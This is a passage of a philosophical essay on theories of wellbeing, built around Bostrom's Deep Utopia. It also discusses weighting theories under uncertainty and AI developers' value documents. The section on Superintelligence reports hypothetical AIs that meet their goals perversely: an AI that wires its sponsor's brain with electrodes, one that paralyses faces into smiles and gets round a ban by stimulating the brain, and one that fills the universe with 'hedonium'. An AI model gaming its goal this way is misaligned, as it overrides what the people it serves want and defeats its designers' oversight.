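Once nobody needs a brain for practical purposes, the question of what it is for besides feeling good becomes pressing. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines that people have developed superintelligence safely and use it well. In this "solved world", machines do every practical task, and technology can change human nature too. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, gives exercise and study as examples of what people would no longer have to do. Tiny robots could condition their bodies while they slept, and an AI could edit new knowledge straight into their brains. Even parents might be redundant. Ginevra Davis explains in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that if children did better with an AI nanny, parents who insisted on raising them themselves would be causing some harm.

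People in a solved world still wouldn't get everything they wanted. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want to own the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. A desire theorist therefore can't assume that a solved world is ideal for everyone in it.

### Goods that could survive in a solved world

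In the same interview, Bostrom describes a good life by starting with nothing and adding its parts in turn. He sets aside the removal of suffering, which he thinks might be reason enough to want such a world, and begins with pleasure. He next adds "experience texture", the richer mental content that can accompany pleasure, such as the contemplation of beauty. He then adds activities that may be worth doing for their own sake, along with the artificial purposes that make them possible. Finally, he adds more natural purposes, which come mostly from people's ties to one another and to their traditions. The Independent describes a similar list in the book, Bostrom's "five rings of defence" against futility. He discusses meaning separately.

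An informed-desire theorist can count any of these goods as a benefit to someone who would want it for its own sake after full reflection, but other theorists have to be more selective.

| Good | Hedonism | Objective-list theory | Strict hybrid theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Yes | If pleasure is on the list | Only pleasure in something worthwhile |
| Texture of experience | Only the pleasure in it | Yes, as knowledge or aesthetic experience | Yes, if the person enjoys it |
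| Activity for its own sake | Only the pleasure in it | Yes, if it amounts to achievement | If it is worthwhile and the person enjoys it |
| Artificial purpose | Only the pleasure in it | Disputed, because the goal is arbitrary | If the pursuit is worthwhile and the person enjoys it |
| Social and cultural ties | Only the pleasure in them | Friendship, yes; tradition is less clear | Yes, if the person enjoys them |
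| Meaning | Only a pleasant feeling of meaning | If the list includes meaning or virtue | If the person also enjoys it |

The phrase "experience texture" is ambiguous. Bostrom's examples include understanding truths, which a list theorist would count as knowledge. But a convincing false proof could have the same texture as a valid one, and Bostrom's remarks don't settle whether the truth matters or only the texture. If only the texture matters, a theory that counted both pleasure and texture would meet the experience requirement without being hedonism. If the truth matters too, the view is closer to Robert Adams's hybrid theory, on which wellbeing is enjoyment of the excellent.

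His model for artificial purpose is golf. A golfer's goal is to get the ball into eighteen holes with a club, so carrying it there wouldn't count. People in a solved world could likewise adopt goals that rule out help from an AI. A desire theorist can count success at such a goal as a benefit if the person really wants it. This looks a little like the edited desire, since people acquire the goal in order to have something to pursue. But unlike the woman who wants to live in the house where she already lives, the golfer has to do something to succeed, and she can fail. List theorists may disagree about whether her success is worth anything, since Hooker counts only significant achievements and Fletcher's list has no such restriction.

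*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, questions whether sport would survive. It describes a computer that knows every weightlifter's genes and training programme and predicts exactly how much each will lift in a year's time. Weightlifters could then compete only over who followed the programme most faithfully. That would still take effort, which some theories consider enough for achievement, but nobody would find out anything by trying.

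Bostrom uses a deliberately simple case to show how social ties can give someone a purpose. A wants B's preferences to be satisfied, and B wants A to do something personally. This gives A a purpose that no machine can take over. A's desire also passes Overvold's test for desires that bear on one's own life, because B's wish can't come true unless A exists.

The Astral Codex Ten review calls some of these arrangements gimmicky. One person might pledge to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, so that the friend has a real reason to climb. A hedonist would see little point in this, because the climb only removes a risk of sadness that the pledge created. Neither person gains unless the scheme itself makes someone happier. Bostrom admits that his two-person case is "a bit hokey". He finds subtler versions in traditions, which people can't keep up by having robots perform the rituals.

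He also expects people to become more aware of what he calls quiet values, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but invisible until the sun goes down. Some of these things may be valuable without benefiting the person who does them. A woman who carries out her dead grandmother's last request does something worthwhile, but her own life may go no better for it. A life can also have the beauty of a tragedy while going badly for the person living it.

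### How much pleasure counts

In the interview, Bostrom calls raw pleasure intellectually uninteresting, but says it "might ultimately be the most important single thing". He thinks people who look down on a life of pleasure might easily change their minds if they could sample what mature technology would offer.

Bostrom thinks we should add other elements, such as beauty and games, to a life that is already blissful, and he says the result seems richer and more appealing. This isn't hedonism, because a hedonist would add them only to make the life more pleasant. He is careful to say only how these lives seem and what may attract many people, so his remarks are good evidence of his leanings but don't state a theory.

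His appeal to sampling doesn't make him a hedonist either, because an informed-desire theorist could also appeal to what people would prefer once they had tried the pleasure. But as with Mill's test, that preference might be only a craving.

The most important single good can count for less than all the others combined. Suppose pleasure contributes 40 units to a good life and four other goods contribute 15 each, for a total of 100. A life with only pleasure would then need 2.5 times as much of it to be equally good. If pleasure contributed 80 units and the others 5 each, 25% more pleasure would be enough. Bostrom's remark is consistent with both sets of numbers, but they have very different implications for the electrode.

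In a passage quoted in the Astral Codex Ten review, Bostrom contrasts the "interestingness value" of Shakespeare, which a reader might exhaust after a few decades, with the "enjoyment value" of a cup of tea. He suggests that the 162,330th cup may be worth as much as one from a century before. Peer, the character whose contentment horrified Yudkowsky, had carved 162,329 table legs. Bostrom probably chose the next number deliberately, and the passage reads like a reply to Yudkowsky.

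Yudkowsky demands novelty, but Bostrom suggests that a repeated pleasure can keep its value, and that interest is another good, which people may run short of. Hedonism is false if interest counts separately from enjoyment. A strict hybrid theory is also false if enjoying tea is a benefit in itself, unless drinking tea is a worthwhile activity. The passage fits an objective list that includes pleasure, though Bostrom hedges it with "might" and "may".

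### Bostrom's earlier writings on value

Twenty years earlier, in *Transhumanist Values* (2003), Bostrom discussed what might make things valuable. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and critics may suspect them of abandoning human values for those of some other kind of being. Bostrom replies using David Lewis's theory that a value is what we would want to want under ideal conditions. On this theory, something could be a value for us now even though we can't appreciate it until we have better minds. The values of enhanced people, or "posthumans", might therefore already be ours.

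Bostrom introduces Lewis's theory as an example ("Take, for example"), only to show that greater values than we can grasp might still depend on our present dispositions. The essay is evidence that he finds the theory reasonable, but not that he has adopted it. He also doesn't use it as a theory of wellbeing, since he points out in the same essay that we can value things other than ourselves. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, rejects Bostrom's wider case that people should become posthuman because it would be a better state. If "better" means better according to our own informed dispositions, as Lewis's theory would suggest, nobody can yet check whether being posthuman would be better.

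Bostrom praises pleasure most extravagantly in a piece of fiction, *Letter from Utopia* (2008). He writes as the reader's possible future self, who urges people to secure life, expand cognition and elevate wellbeing. On wellbeing, the letter-writer describes silos of pleasure, which the people of Utopia sprinkle in their tea, and says that if their feeling turned into tears of gratitude, rivers would overflow. The Astral Codex Ten review quotes this line to describe the bliss available to people in *Deep Utopia* (2024).

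The letter-writer seems to use "well-being" to mean feeling good, which would make the letter hedonist if this were a philosophical definition. Other passages are less clear. The letter-writer calls mind "also an end", not only a means, because Utopia will exist in people's awareness. A hedonist could agree, since pleasure exists there too. The letter-writer also warns that fools will build fools' paradises. The nearest the letter comes to explaining this is that every emotion has a function, so careless removal could do damage, which a hedonist would also want to avoid. In any case, the letter-writer is a character trying to win the reader over.

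*Superintelligence*, published six years later, presents pleasure as a danger. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it does this by answering questions helpfully and earning money. Once it is clever enough, it finds that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain achieve the goal more reliably. Bostrom remarks that becoming "a grinning idiot" might not have been what the sponsor wanted.

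IEET, a website on the ethics of new technology, summarises the related examples. An AI that aims to make people smile paralyses their faces into smiles. If its programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it uses electrodes to keep them in a "bliss loop". A forced smile is only a sign of wellbeing, so any theorist can deny that it is the real thing. But a plain hedonist would call the bliss loop a success if the pleasure was real and lasting.

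Bostrom complains that the sponsor might not have wanted the result. This could be the start of a desire theory, but he doesn't need one to argue that machines may fulfil a goal in ways their makers never intended. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses happiness as one example of a human value among many, and writes that programmers would face similar problems with justice or freedom. They would have to define the value in computer code, and a philosopher's phrase such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" wouldn't help. Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* includes his example of an AI with hedonism as its final goal, which would fill the universe with "hedonium" and leave out any mental faculty that pleasure didn't require. A hedonist might welcome this outcome but still worry that an AI with a slightly wrong definition of pleasure could fill the universe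 with matter that felt nothing.

Someone could hold most of these views together. They could accept Lewis's theory as the answer to the explanatory question, and believe that fully informed people would want pleasure most, followed by beauty, activity and friendship. They could also object to a machine that wired up its sponsor without first working out what he would want on reflection.

This combination makes it harder to rely on the sponsor's reluctance. If perfect acquaintance with the bliss loop would lead him to want it, then his refusal comes from ignorance, as Bostrom suspects of people who sneer at pleasure. The objection would then have to be that he didn't consent, or that he lost everything except pleasure. A hedonist about wellbeing can object to the lack of consent but not to the loss. A hedonist also can't accept that texture and activity improve an already blissful life if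 they don't make it more pleasant.

Bostrom's emphasis has changed. In 2003 he reassured readers that exploring posthuman values didn't entail giving up their present ones. In the 2024 interview he says that life in a solved world might require people to give up or rethink some values. The statements are compatible, because the first is about exploring values and the second is about which values could survive in a solved world. But on Lewis's theory, giving up values is a real loss if people would still want to want them after full reflection.

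The combined theory is a reader's reconstruction. At the end of the interview, the host asks Bostrom to describe his views on metaethics and moral truth. Bostrom answers that he has no good label for them and tends to think in several "superpositions" at once.

### The four interventions

Reviewers of *Deep Utopia* often use "wireheading" for any direct production of bliss, whether or not it benefits the person. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, safe wireheading in this broad sense limits how badly life in a solved world could go, because anyone who found nothing else to do could live in perfect bliss forever. Bostrom urges readers not to dismiss this possibility. But the review also describes someone who walks through the woods at sunrise and feels a different mixture of joys in the afternoon. That person has much more variety than someone with the electrode.

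In his interview, Bostrom starts with a life that contains only pleasure, like the one the electrode would give, and pictures a junkie on a flea-infested mattress. He then adds goods such as beauty and friends, each meant as an improvement, so he regards the electrode as worse than an equally pleasant life that includes them. People in a solved world could have that richer life, and choosing the electrode over it would be wireheading in the narrower sense. The test case instead compares the electrode with an ordinary present-day life, which has friends and work but far less pleasure. Bostrom doesn't say which of those two is better, and his remark about the most important single thing doesn't settle it.

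Bostrom also leaves open whether a simulated life would be a good one. When the interviewer says it matters to him whether his companions are conscious, Bostrom replies that people might eventually stop thinking about the question, and that some artificial companions might really be conscious. He adds that he isn't advocating a life among such companions. He wants to find out whether the initial disgust at the idea is justified or only a prejudice. But his account of social ties gives one reason to think the user of the simulation loses something. If her friends have no preferences, she can't gain a real purpose by satisfying them, even if she is sure they need her.

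People in Bostrom's "plastic" utopia can alter their own desires at will, as Arena Magazine notes, so such an edit would be easy to make. Bostrom seems relaxed about these changes. He suggests that people could adopt a new preference simply to give a friend something to do. According to the Astral Codex Ten review, he also suggests that people who ran out of interesting art could slightly change their standards of what is interesting, and so enjoy ever finer distinctions. Yudkowsky would probably see these people as milder versions of Peer. But the changes in Bostrom's examples give people something more to do or notice, while the woman who now most wants to live in her own house gets neither. His remarks show only that her edit lacks the advantages he claims for other changes of desire, not that it harms her.

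The raised mood baseline has the clearest support. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom complains that each person's usual level of happiness seems to be largely genetic, so people born without the right temperament don't find lasting joy. He lists this among the human limitations that technology might overcome. He has also considered what would happen to the useful functions of bad feelings. In a passage described in the Bayesian Investor blog's *Book review*, he imagines an "exoskin" of invisible sensors that pulls a person's hand off a hot plate without any pain. For Bostrom, raising the baseline is a success as long as people keep the benefits that unpleasant emotions used to provide.

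### The space heater that inherited a fortune

In all four cases, the benefactor starts with a person who already has feelings and wishes. Bostrom's fictional students have to read a story about a beneficiary with neither. In the Astral Codex Ten review's summary, the richest man in the world dies and leaves all his money to a foundation that must spend it on the welfare of a cheap space heater. His stated reason is that the heater improved his life, while the people around him were ungrateful. The trustees, who have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend, add an AI to the heater, and it gradually becomes superintelligent.

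If hedonism is true, nothing can benefit the original heater, because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. The trustees can give pleasure only to the mind they create, and they have to ask whether that mind is the heater or a new being inside it.

An informed-desire theory has no starting point in the heater's case, because the heater has no desires. Railton's adviser starts from a person's tastes and circumstances, and the heater has only circumstances. The trustees therefore have to choose its first desires, and in doing so they set the standard for their own success. If they gave it a strong desire to be a space heater, they could satisfy that desire quickly and leave most of the money unspent.

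List theorists could say that knowledge and friendship are good for the heater as soon as it can have them, but they would still need to explain why gaining that ability is good for it. A perfectionist might answer that a thing's good lies in completing its nature, but that would imply that the trustees should have had the heater serviced so that it heated well, instead of giving it new abilities.

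At the end of the story, a character whom the reviewer takes for Bostrom's mouthpiece raises another possibility, that the heater might have refused any further improvement as soon as it had an AI and asked the trustees to disconnect it. On a simple desire theory, they would have some reason to grant this wish. An informed-desire theorist would ask whether the heater would still want to be disconnected if it understood what it was giving up, but the answer may depend on how the trustees built it. A list theorist would see disconnection as the loss of every good the heater might have had, and would count only its autonomy as a reason to disconnect it.

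Yudkowsky's infants, who don't wish to become adults, raise a similar problem. But they have parents and a normal course of growth for a benefactor to protect, and the heater has neither. Bostrom's 2003 argument doesn't help the trustees, because it starts from dispositions that people already have, and the heater had none. So on Lewis's theory, nothing was a value for the heater before the trustees intervened. The story poses a hard problem for every theory of wellbeing, and the reviewer reports no answer from Bostrom.

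### Whether meaning is part of wellbeing

Most of *Deep Utopia* is about purpose and meaning, which may not be parts of wellbeing. In the interview, Bostrom describes a purpose as something worthwhile that takes effort over time and draws on a person's abilities. As Hammerton explains, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. People whose efforts are redundant couldn't meet this condition.

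Bostrom replies that they could still be virtuous people who love and appreciate the good around them, and would have better opportunities to do so than we have. His own theory, which he calls "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", allows their lives to be meaningful even if they produce nothing of value.

A meaningful life could still be bad for the person living it, as it may be for a doctor who wears herself out in an epidemic. But the distinction between meaning and wellbeing is controversial. Kershnar, in *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, objected that Metz hadn't given enough evidence that meaning is distinct from objective wellbeing, and Metz (2014) replied. Matheson (2015), in *Fundamentality and Extradimensional Final Value*, argues that meaning adds value along its own dimension, much as depth adds to a solid. Adding depth to a square makes a cube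 but doesn't change the square's area. Similarly, if wellbeing is one of the other dimensions, a life without meaning could contain just as much of it.

On Matheson's view, people in a solved world might lose all meaning without being worse off, although their lives would lack something valuable. If meaning is instead part of objective wellbeing, losing it makes them worse off unless something else makes up for the loss. Bostrom's reply to Metz would then work only if loving the good benefits the person who loves it. Fletcher's list implies that it does, because the list includes virtue, but Hooker rejects virtue as a separate benefit.

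Hammerton also reports Bostrom's argument that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning. In this argument, meaning and pleasure both contribute to a single total, but that total could be the overall value of a life rather than wellbeing. A lack of the feeling of meaning would be easier to fix than a lack of meaning itself. People already describe experiences with MDMA as among the most meaningful of their lives, and the Astral Codex Ten review predicts that people in a solved world could have such feelings whenever they want. A hedonist would count how pleasant these feelings were, regardless of whether they were accurate.

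Some critics question how much people would miss having a purpose. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor thinks Bostrom focuses too much on values that are mostly adaptations to recent conditions. Bostrom mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, but the reviewer considers this a stronger argument than his main ones and wonders why he treats it as a minor detail. If the need for purpose fades over the centuries, a desire theorist can say that the loss fades too, as long as people would still be indifferent if well informed. A list theorist who counts purpose as a good would say that people had merely stopped noticing the loss. Agatonović (2025), in an article on *Deep Utopia*, observes that work has traditionally been a means of self-realization. This is close to a perfectionist's reason for valuing work, and it would apply even to people who were glad to stop working.

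The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that people would run out of things to strive for. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that any advanced AI that copies itself and passes on its traits will start an evolutionary lineage. If copies appear faster than they disappear, their numbers grow exponentially. Resources remain finite, even if our descendants can use nearly all the energy in a region that expands at almost the speed of light. Anyone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy would have to compete with ten thousand other superintelligences that had different plans for it. Schwitzgebel expects some of this competition to take the form of cooperation, but he thinks the competition would give everyone something difficult and important to do.

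The scarcity that Schwitzgebel predicts would restore purpose mainly for the competitors. Bostrom notes in the interview that people who want more could not necessarily get it by working, because AI would do the work better. Humans who stayed much as they are could therefore live in a world full of struggle and still have nothing useful to contribute.

### Weighing the goods

Hammerton makes the most serious criticism of the book as a guide to wellbeing, which is that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh different sources of value against one another. Bostrom suggests that the pleasures of a solved world may compensate for a lack of meaning, but without such an account, nobody can tell whether they would be enough. Hammerton adds that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals. Hammerton also anticipates the reply that Bostrom never set out to work through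 the technical side of value theory.

Bostrom says much the same in the interview. He designed the book as an experience that would help readers think for themselves, rather than as a thesis with an argument for it, and he hopes that people in an AI company or a government will read it before they decide what kind of future to aim for. Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia* notes that a fictional lecturer let him keep some distance from the ideas and attack them from different sides.

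This is a fair defence against the complaint that the book has no thesis. The lack of weights for the different values may also do little harm in a solved world that offers every good at once, because people who can have both bliss and friendship don't need to know which matters more. But the people Bostrom hopes to prepare would still face choices in which one good excludes another. He briefly suggests areas without utopia's protections, where climbers could again risk their lives. The Astral Codex Ten review asks what should happen when someone there falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue. Whoever wrote the rules would have to decide how much risk of death a real challenge was worth.

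A thought experiment in the book could help. As Arena Magazine describes it, a coin toss gives you either a perfect life or death, and Bostrom asks at what odds you would accept. Let V be the value of the rest of your present life, let P be the value of the perfect one, and count death as zero. If you maximise expected value, you should accept whenever the chance of winning is greater than V/P. Someone who would accept only if the chance were above 50% must value the perfect life twice as much as the rest of their present one.

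The same question could be used to roughly estimate the value of a single good. Suppose that person would accept a 40% chance of the perfect life if it included real purposes, but would insist on 50% if all its purposes were artificial. The first life is then worth 2.5 times their present one and the second only twice as much, so real purposes add half the value of their present life. The method measures people's preferences, which may reflect concern for their families or fear of dying. A hedonist or a list theorist could say that people who give such answers are mistaken about what is good for them.

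Bostrom has since considered a similar gamble for all of humanity. Steven Levy interviewed Bostrom, a self-described "fretful optimist", for Wired in May 2026 (*Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*). Levy describes a recent paper in which Bostrom suggests that a small chance of AI killing all humans might be worth taking, because advanced AI might free people from a "universal death sentence". The suggestion doesn't commit him to any theory of wellbeing, since on all of them a long, good life is better than a short one. But how much risk is acceptable depends on how good the long life would be. Someone who thinks that a solved world would lack meaning, and that no amount of pleasure could make up for it, should accept less risk than a hedonist would.

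## Acting without choosing a theory

Introductions to utilitarianism often say that readers can start helping people before they know which theory of wellbeing is true, because the rival theories recommend similar actions in practice. This argument depends on human psychology. Most of us want things that are worth having, such as friends, health and interesting work. We are usually happier when we get what we want, and when something makes us happy, we tend to want more of it. Curing a child of malaria therefore benefits her whether wellbeing consists of pleasure, fulfilled desires or a list of objective goods.

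### Why the theories agree in practice

The argument holds up fairly well for present-day charities and governments. The Happier Lives Institute accepts that the theories often converge, but treats how much they disagree as a question for research, which needs a valid measure for each theory. It matches hedonism with surveys of how people feel from moment to moment. Life satisfaction surveys ask people to judge their lives overall, which suits a "global" desire theory that counts only desires about one's whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. The two kinds of survey usually give similar results about what is good for people, but they differ somewhat over money, because a high income raises life satisfaction more than it raises happiness.

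This agreement depends on causes that a superintelligence could interfere with. The electrode supplies pleasure without the activities people care about, which they now need for most of their pleasure. The simulated life lets people feel successful without having to succeed at anything, which is usually impossible now. An editor can make people want whatever they already have, whereas they now usually want things because of what those things are like. Some textbooks that make the argument acknowledge this, and predict that the choice of theory will matter more once people can engineer their own minds.

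A defender could reply that a superintelligence needn't separate these goods just because it can. It could give people intense pleasure, real friends and success in the projects they care about. That would make an ordinary life better according to all the theories.

Supporters of different theories would still disagree about where to stop. Taller people tend to be heavier, but the tallest person in a large city is probably not the heaviest. Similarly, the most pleasant life that technology could produce is unlikely to be the one with the most friendship and achievement, since friends take up attention that could go to bliss. A benefactor with little power can only move people slightly in a direction that all the theories favour, but a very powerful one can reach the extremes, where the best life differs from theory to theory.

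### Favouring what every theory approves

A cautious benefactor could limit itself to changes that at least one theory counts as an improvement and none counts as a loss. The raised mood baseline comes closest to meeting this standard. Hedonists approve of it, nearly everyone would want it if they were informed, and it doesn't take away anyone's friendships or achievements. The other three interventions fail because each takes away something that at least one theory counts as good for people.

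Under this rule, any theory can block an action, however implausible the theory. If a benefactor thought there was a 1% chance that hardship is good for people in itself, the rule would forbid the benefactor to relieve anyone's pain. Leaving out unlikely theories avoids this problem, but someone has to decide how unlikely a theory must be to be left out.

The rule also gives no guidance when every option is bad on some theory. For example, the only effective treatment for a mathematician in constant pain might end her ability to do mathematics. Hedonism favours the treatment if the relief outweighs the pleasure she gets from her work. A list theory might favour leaving her untreated for the sake of her achievements. The rule forbids the treatment, but only because it compares each option with her present condition. If she had already had the treatment, the rule would forbid reversing it.

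Even when the rule gives an answer, a hedonist may think it far too cautious, because a machine that raised everyone's mood only a little would withhold almost all the pleasure it could provide.

### Weighting the theories

A benefactor could weight each theory by how probable they think it is (their credence in it), rather than give each theory a veto. For each possible life, they would multiply each theory's score by their credence in that theory and add up the results. They would then choose the life with the highest total.

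Suppose the benefactor has a credence of 40% in hedonism and 30% in each of the other two theories. The scores below are invented, and each column uses that theory's own units.

| Life | Hedonism (40%) | Informed-desire theory (30%) | Objective-list theory (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Electrode | 100 | 10 | 10 |

If a point is worth the same in every column, the ordinary life scores (0.4 × 10) + (0.3 × 50) + (0.3 × 50) = 34 and the electrode scores 40 + 3 + 3 = 46. If a point in the last two columns is worth two points in the hedonism column, the ranking reverses, with the ordinary life scoring 4 + 30 + 30 = 64 and the electrode 40 + 6 + 6 = 52.

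In general, if a point in the last two columns is worth k hedonist points, the electrode's advantage is

(0.4 × 90) − k(0.6 × 40) = 36 − 24k

The electrode is the better choice if k is less than 1.5 and the worse choice if k is greater. The benefactor's credences are the same in both cases, so the choice depends on k, and none of the theories includes a value for it. A hedonist can say that the electrode is ten times as pleasant as the ordinary life, and a list theorist can say that it is a fifth as valuable, but we can't tell from either statement whether the hedonist's gain is larger than the list theorist's loss.

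A good that appears in two theories might help us match their scales. Pleasure counts under hedonism and is also on Hooker's list, so we could assume that a pleasant evening benefits someone equally under both. A hedonist might object that pleasure matters more if it is the only thing that matters. This method also doesn't work for an informed-desire theory, because a pleasure benefits someone on that theory only if their informed self would want it.

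Treating all points as equal becomes dangerous when a superintelligence can produce enormous amounts of pleasure. If the electrode scored 10,000 on hedonism, a benefactor with only 1% credence in hedonism would count 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 points for the electrode and 0.99 × 40 = 39.6 points against it. The benefactor would therefore wire people up because of a theory it considered almost certainly false.

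#### Normalizing by variance

The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended a statistical remedy. It rescales each theory's scores so that they are equally spread out, which prevents a theory from dominating merely because its numbers are large. Let cᵢ be the credence in theory i, let wᵢ(x) be that theory's score for life x, and let μᵢ and σᵢ be the mean and standard deviation of all its scores. The combined score is

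V(x) = Σ cᵢ(wᵢ(x) − μᵢ)/σᵢ

If the comparison includes only the two lives in the table, each theory's scores are exactly two standard deviations apart. Hedonism contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 in favour of the electrode, and the other theories contribute 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 against it. The electrode loses, and would lose by the same margin if it scored 10,000 on hedonism.

The result changes if the calculation also includes two lives that nobody is offering, both exactly as pleasant as the ordinary life. One is full of friendship and fulfilled ambitions, and scores 170 on each of the other two theories. The second is full of betrayal and failure, and scores −110 on each. The standard deviation of those theories' scores rises from 20 to 100, so the ordinary life's 40-point lead under them shrinks from two standard deviations to 0.4. The standard deviation for hedonism falls from 45 to about 39, so the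 electrode's 90-point lead under it grows from two standard deviations to about 2.3. The electrode now beats the ordinary life by about 0.92 to 0.24.

Defenders can avoid this by measuring the spread across all possible lives, so that nobody can skew the result by choosing examples. But they then have to decide which lives are possible and how much each one counts, and the result may change when technology makes new extremes possible. A hedonist can also object that, if hedonism is true, the difference between an ordinary life and the best possible bliss may be vast, and rescaling hides that difference.

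#### A parliament of theories

The moral parliament, which Bostrom proposed in 2009, is an imaginary assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. With the credences in the table, 40 of 100 delegates would be hedonists, 30 informed-desire theorists and 30 list theorists. The theories don't need a common scale, because delegates need to know only what their own theory recommends and how much each decision matters by its standards. Muehlhauser and Williamson later used the same device to reconcile different versions of one person.

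In a simple vote between the ordinary life and the electrode, the hedonists would lose by 60 to 40. They could do better by bargaining. For example, they could agree to stop asking for the electrode if the other delegates supported a much higher mood baseline for everyone, which would require little sacrifice from those delegates. To prevent a bare majority from ignoring everyone else, Bostrom suggested that delegates should negotiate as if a lottery would settle each issue, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. The option with the most votes would actually win.

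Bargaining is the most attractive of the weighting methods because it tends to find compromises that all sides can accept. But the compromise depends on what happens if the sides fail to agree. If people keep their ordinary lives by default, the hedonists have to make concessions to change anything, whereas if the default were pleasure produced by an electrode, the others would have to make concessions to avoid it.

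A fair compromise between theories can also be a strange way to treat people. Suppose the parliament decides for a million people. The hedonists might accept the electrode for 400,000 of them, matching their share of the seats, and ordinary lives for the rest. Yet no theory in the parliament implies that one person should have the electrode because another doesn't.

### Letting each person choose

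A benefactor could avoid weighing theories by letting people decide for themselves. *Positive Alignment* (May 2026), by researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, takes this approach. It distinguishes guidance that people have consented to from goals that experts define or enforce on their behalf. One user might want a system that just follows instructions, while another might want one that holds them to their long-term ambitions. The paper compares the second arrangement to hiring a lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client but lets the client make the final choice.

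This is a policy about who decides, so people with different theories of wellbeing can support it. A hedonist may support it because they think people usually know best what they enjoy. That reason weakens when a machine can predict people's enjoyment better than they can, though a hedonist could still respect their choices as a matter of ethics.

Someone also has to decide which choices count. The Happier Lives Institute describes an example of Parfit's in which a person becomes addicted to a cheap, readily available drug that gives no pleasure but causes intense pain when withheld. Every day, the addict has a powerful desire for the drug and satisfies it. A machine that counted daily choices would record a success each day, although the addict may not want an addicted life. Portenoy's patient, who begged her relatives to keep her brain stimulator from her and then demanded it back, made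 both choices herself, so a machine designed to respect her choices would need a reason to favor one over the other.

Edited desires make the problem worse, because a machine that edits the woman to love her house also changes what she will say when it asks her. The rule that worked best for desire theorists, which defers to her unedited self, could protect her here too. But a benefactor who adopts that rule is no longer simply letting people choose, because it overrules what the woman now says she wants in favor of her unedited self's wishes.

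Infants can't choose because they have no view about how their lives should go, and people with advanced dementia may have lost theirs. These cases are a particular problem for global desire theories, which provide no way to ascribe wellbeing to a being without desires about its life overall. The Happier Lives Institute gives the example of dogs, which most people think can be well or badly off.

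A guardian could keep as many of a child's options open as possible until the child is old enough to decide. This works for some decisions, such as whether to use an experience machine, but not for choices that shape the person who will later decide. Suppose parents can choose whether their daughter will be ambitious or easily contented. Either daughter may grow up glad of her own temperament, so waiting for her opinion doesn't help. Leaving her temperament to chance is also a choice, since her parents could have changed it. They need some idea of what would be good for her before she has any desires to consult.

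### Wellbeing as an aim for current AI systems

AI developers already face a milder version of these problems. Their systems can't edit desires directly, but they can influence what people want when people ask them for advice, company or help with work. Some recent documents tell AI systems to care about users' wellbeing, or propose ways to measure how well the systems promote it.

#### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

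In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, a new statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have, written principally by Askell and Carlsmith. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the document as a crucial part of how the company trains the models. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to give appropriate weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests, and to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives.

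The passage on wellbeing includes a test for when people should rely on Claude, though it doesn't define flourishing or give a way to measure it. Acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills may need a different kind of help. If the woman who loves her town's history asked Claude to write the book, Claude would have to work out whether she wanted a finished book or to write one herself. This test fits informed-desire theory best, since the answer depends on her considered wishes.

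Claude can also draw on what Askell and Carlsmith call humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life, to avoid imposing its own notion of what is good for people. They describe flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and honesty, real connection and support for personal growth as signs of care. These examples resemble an objective list, but they are mainly good and bad ways to treat people, and a hedonist could accept them as advice on how to make people happy.

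The constitution is much firmer about deception. Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people consider kind, so it should refuse to forge the letter telling Parfit's exile that his children are flourishing. Askell and Carlsmith defend this on ethical grounds, and also because people need to trust what AI systems tell them and Claude talks to so many people that small lies could badly damage that trust. A hedonist who believed the letter would make the exile better off could still accept all these reasons for refusing to write it.

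#### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the revision of October 29, 2026, which organises the guidance around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of the five is wellbeing itself. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant norms and doing reliable work. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

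The document comes closest to informed-desire theory in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model should consider how users might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. For example, someone about to send an angry email might regret it on reflection. The model can point this out, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would conclude as the user's choice.

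CEV would have a machine act on such predictions, at least where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Someone can accept OpenAI's rule and still think that a person's good is what they would want if well informed. The rule limits what a model may do about that good, partly because a model that privately decides what people "really" want may be paternalistic. But the rule is little help with an infant, who can't yet decide, or with a user whose desires the model has already changed, since the user's decision may reflect the model's influence.

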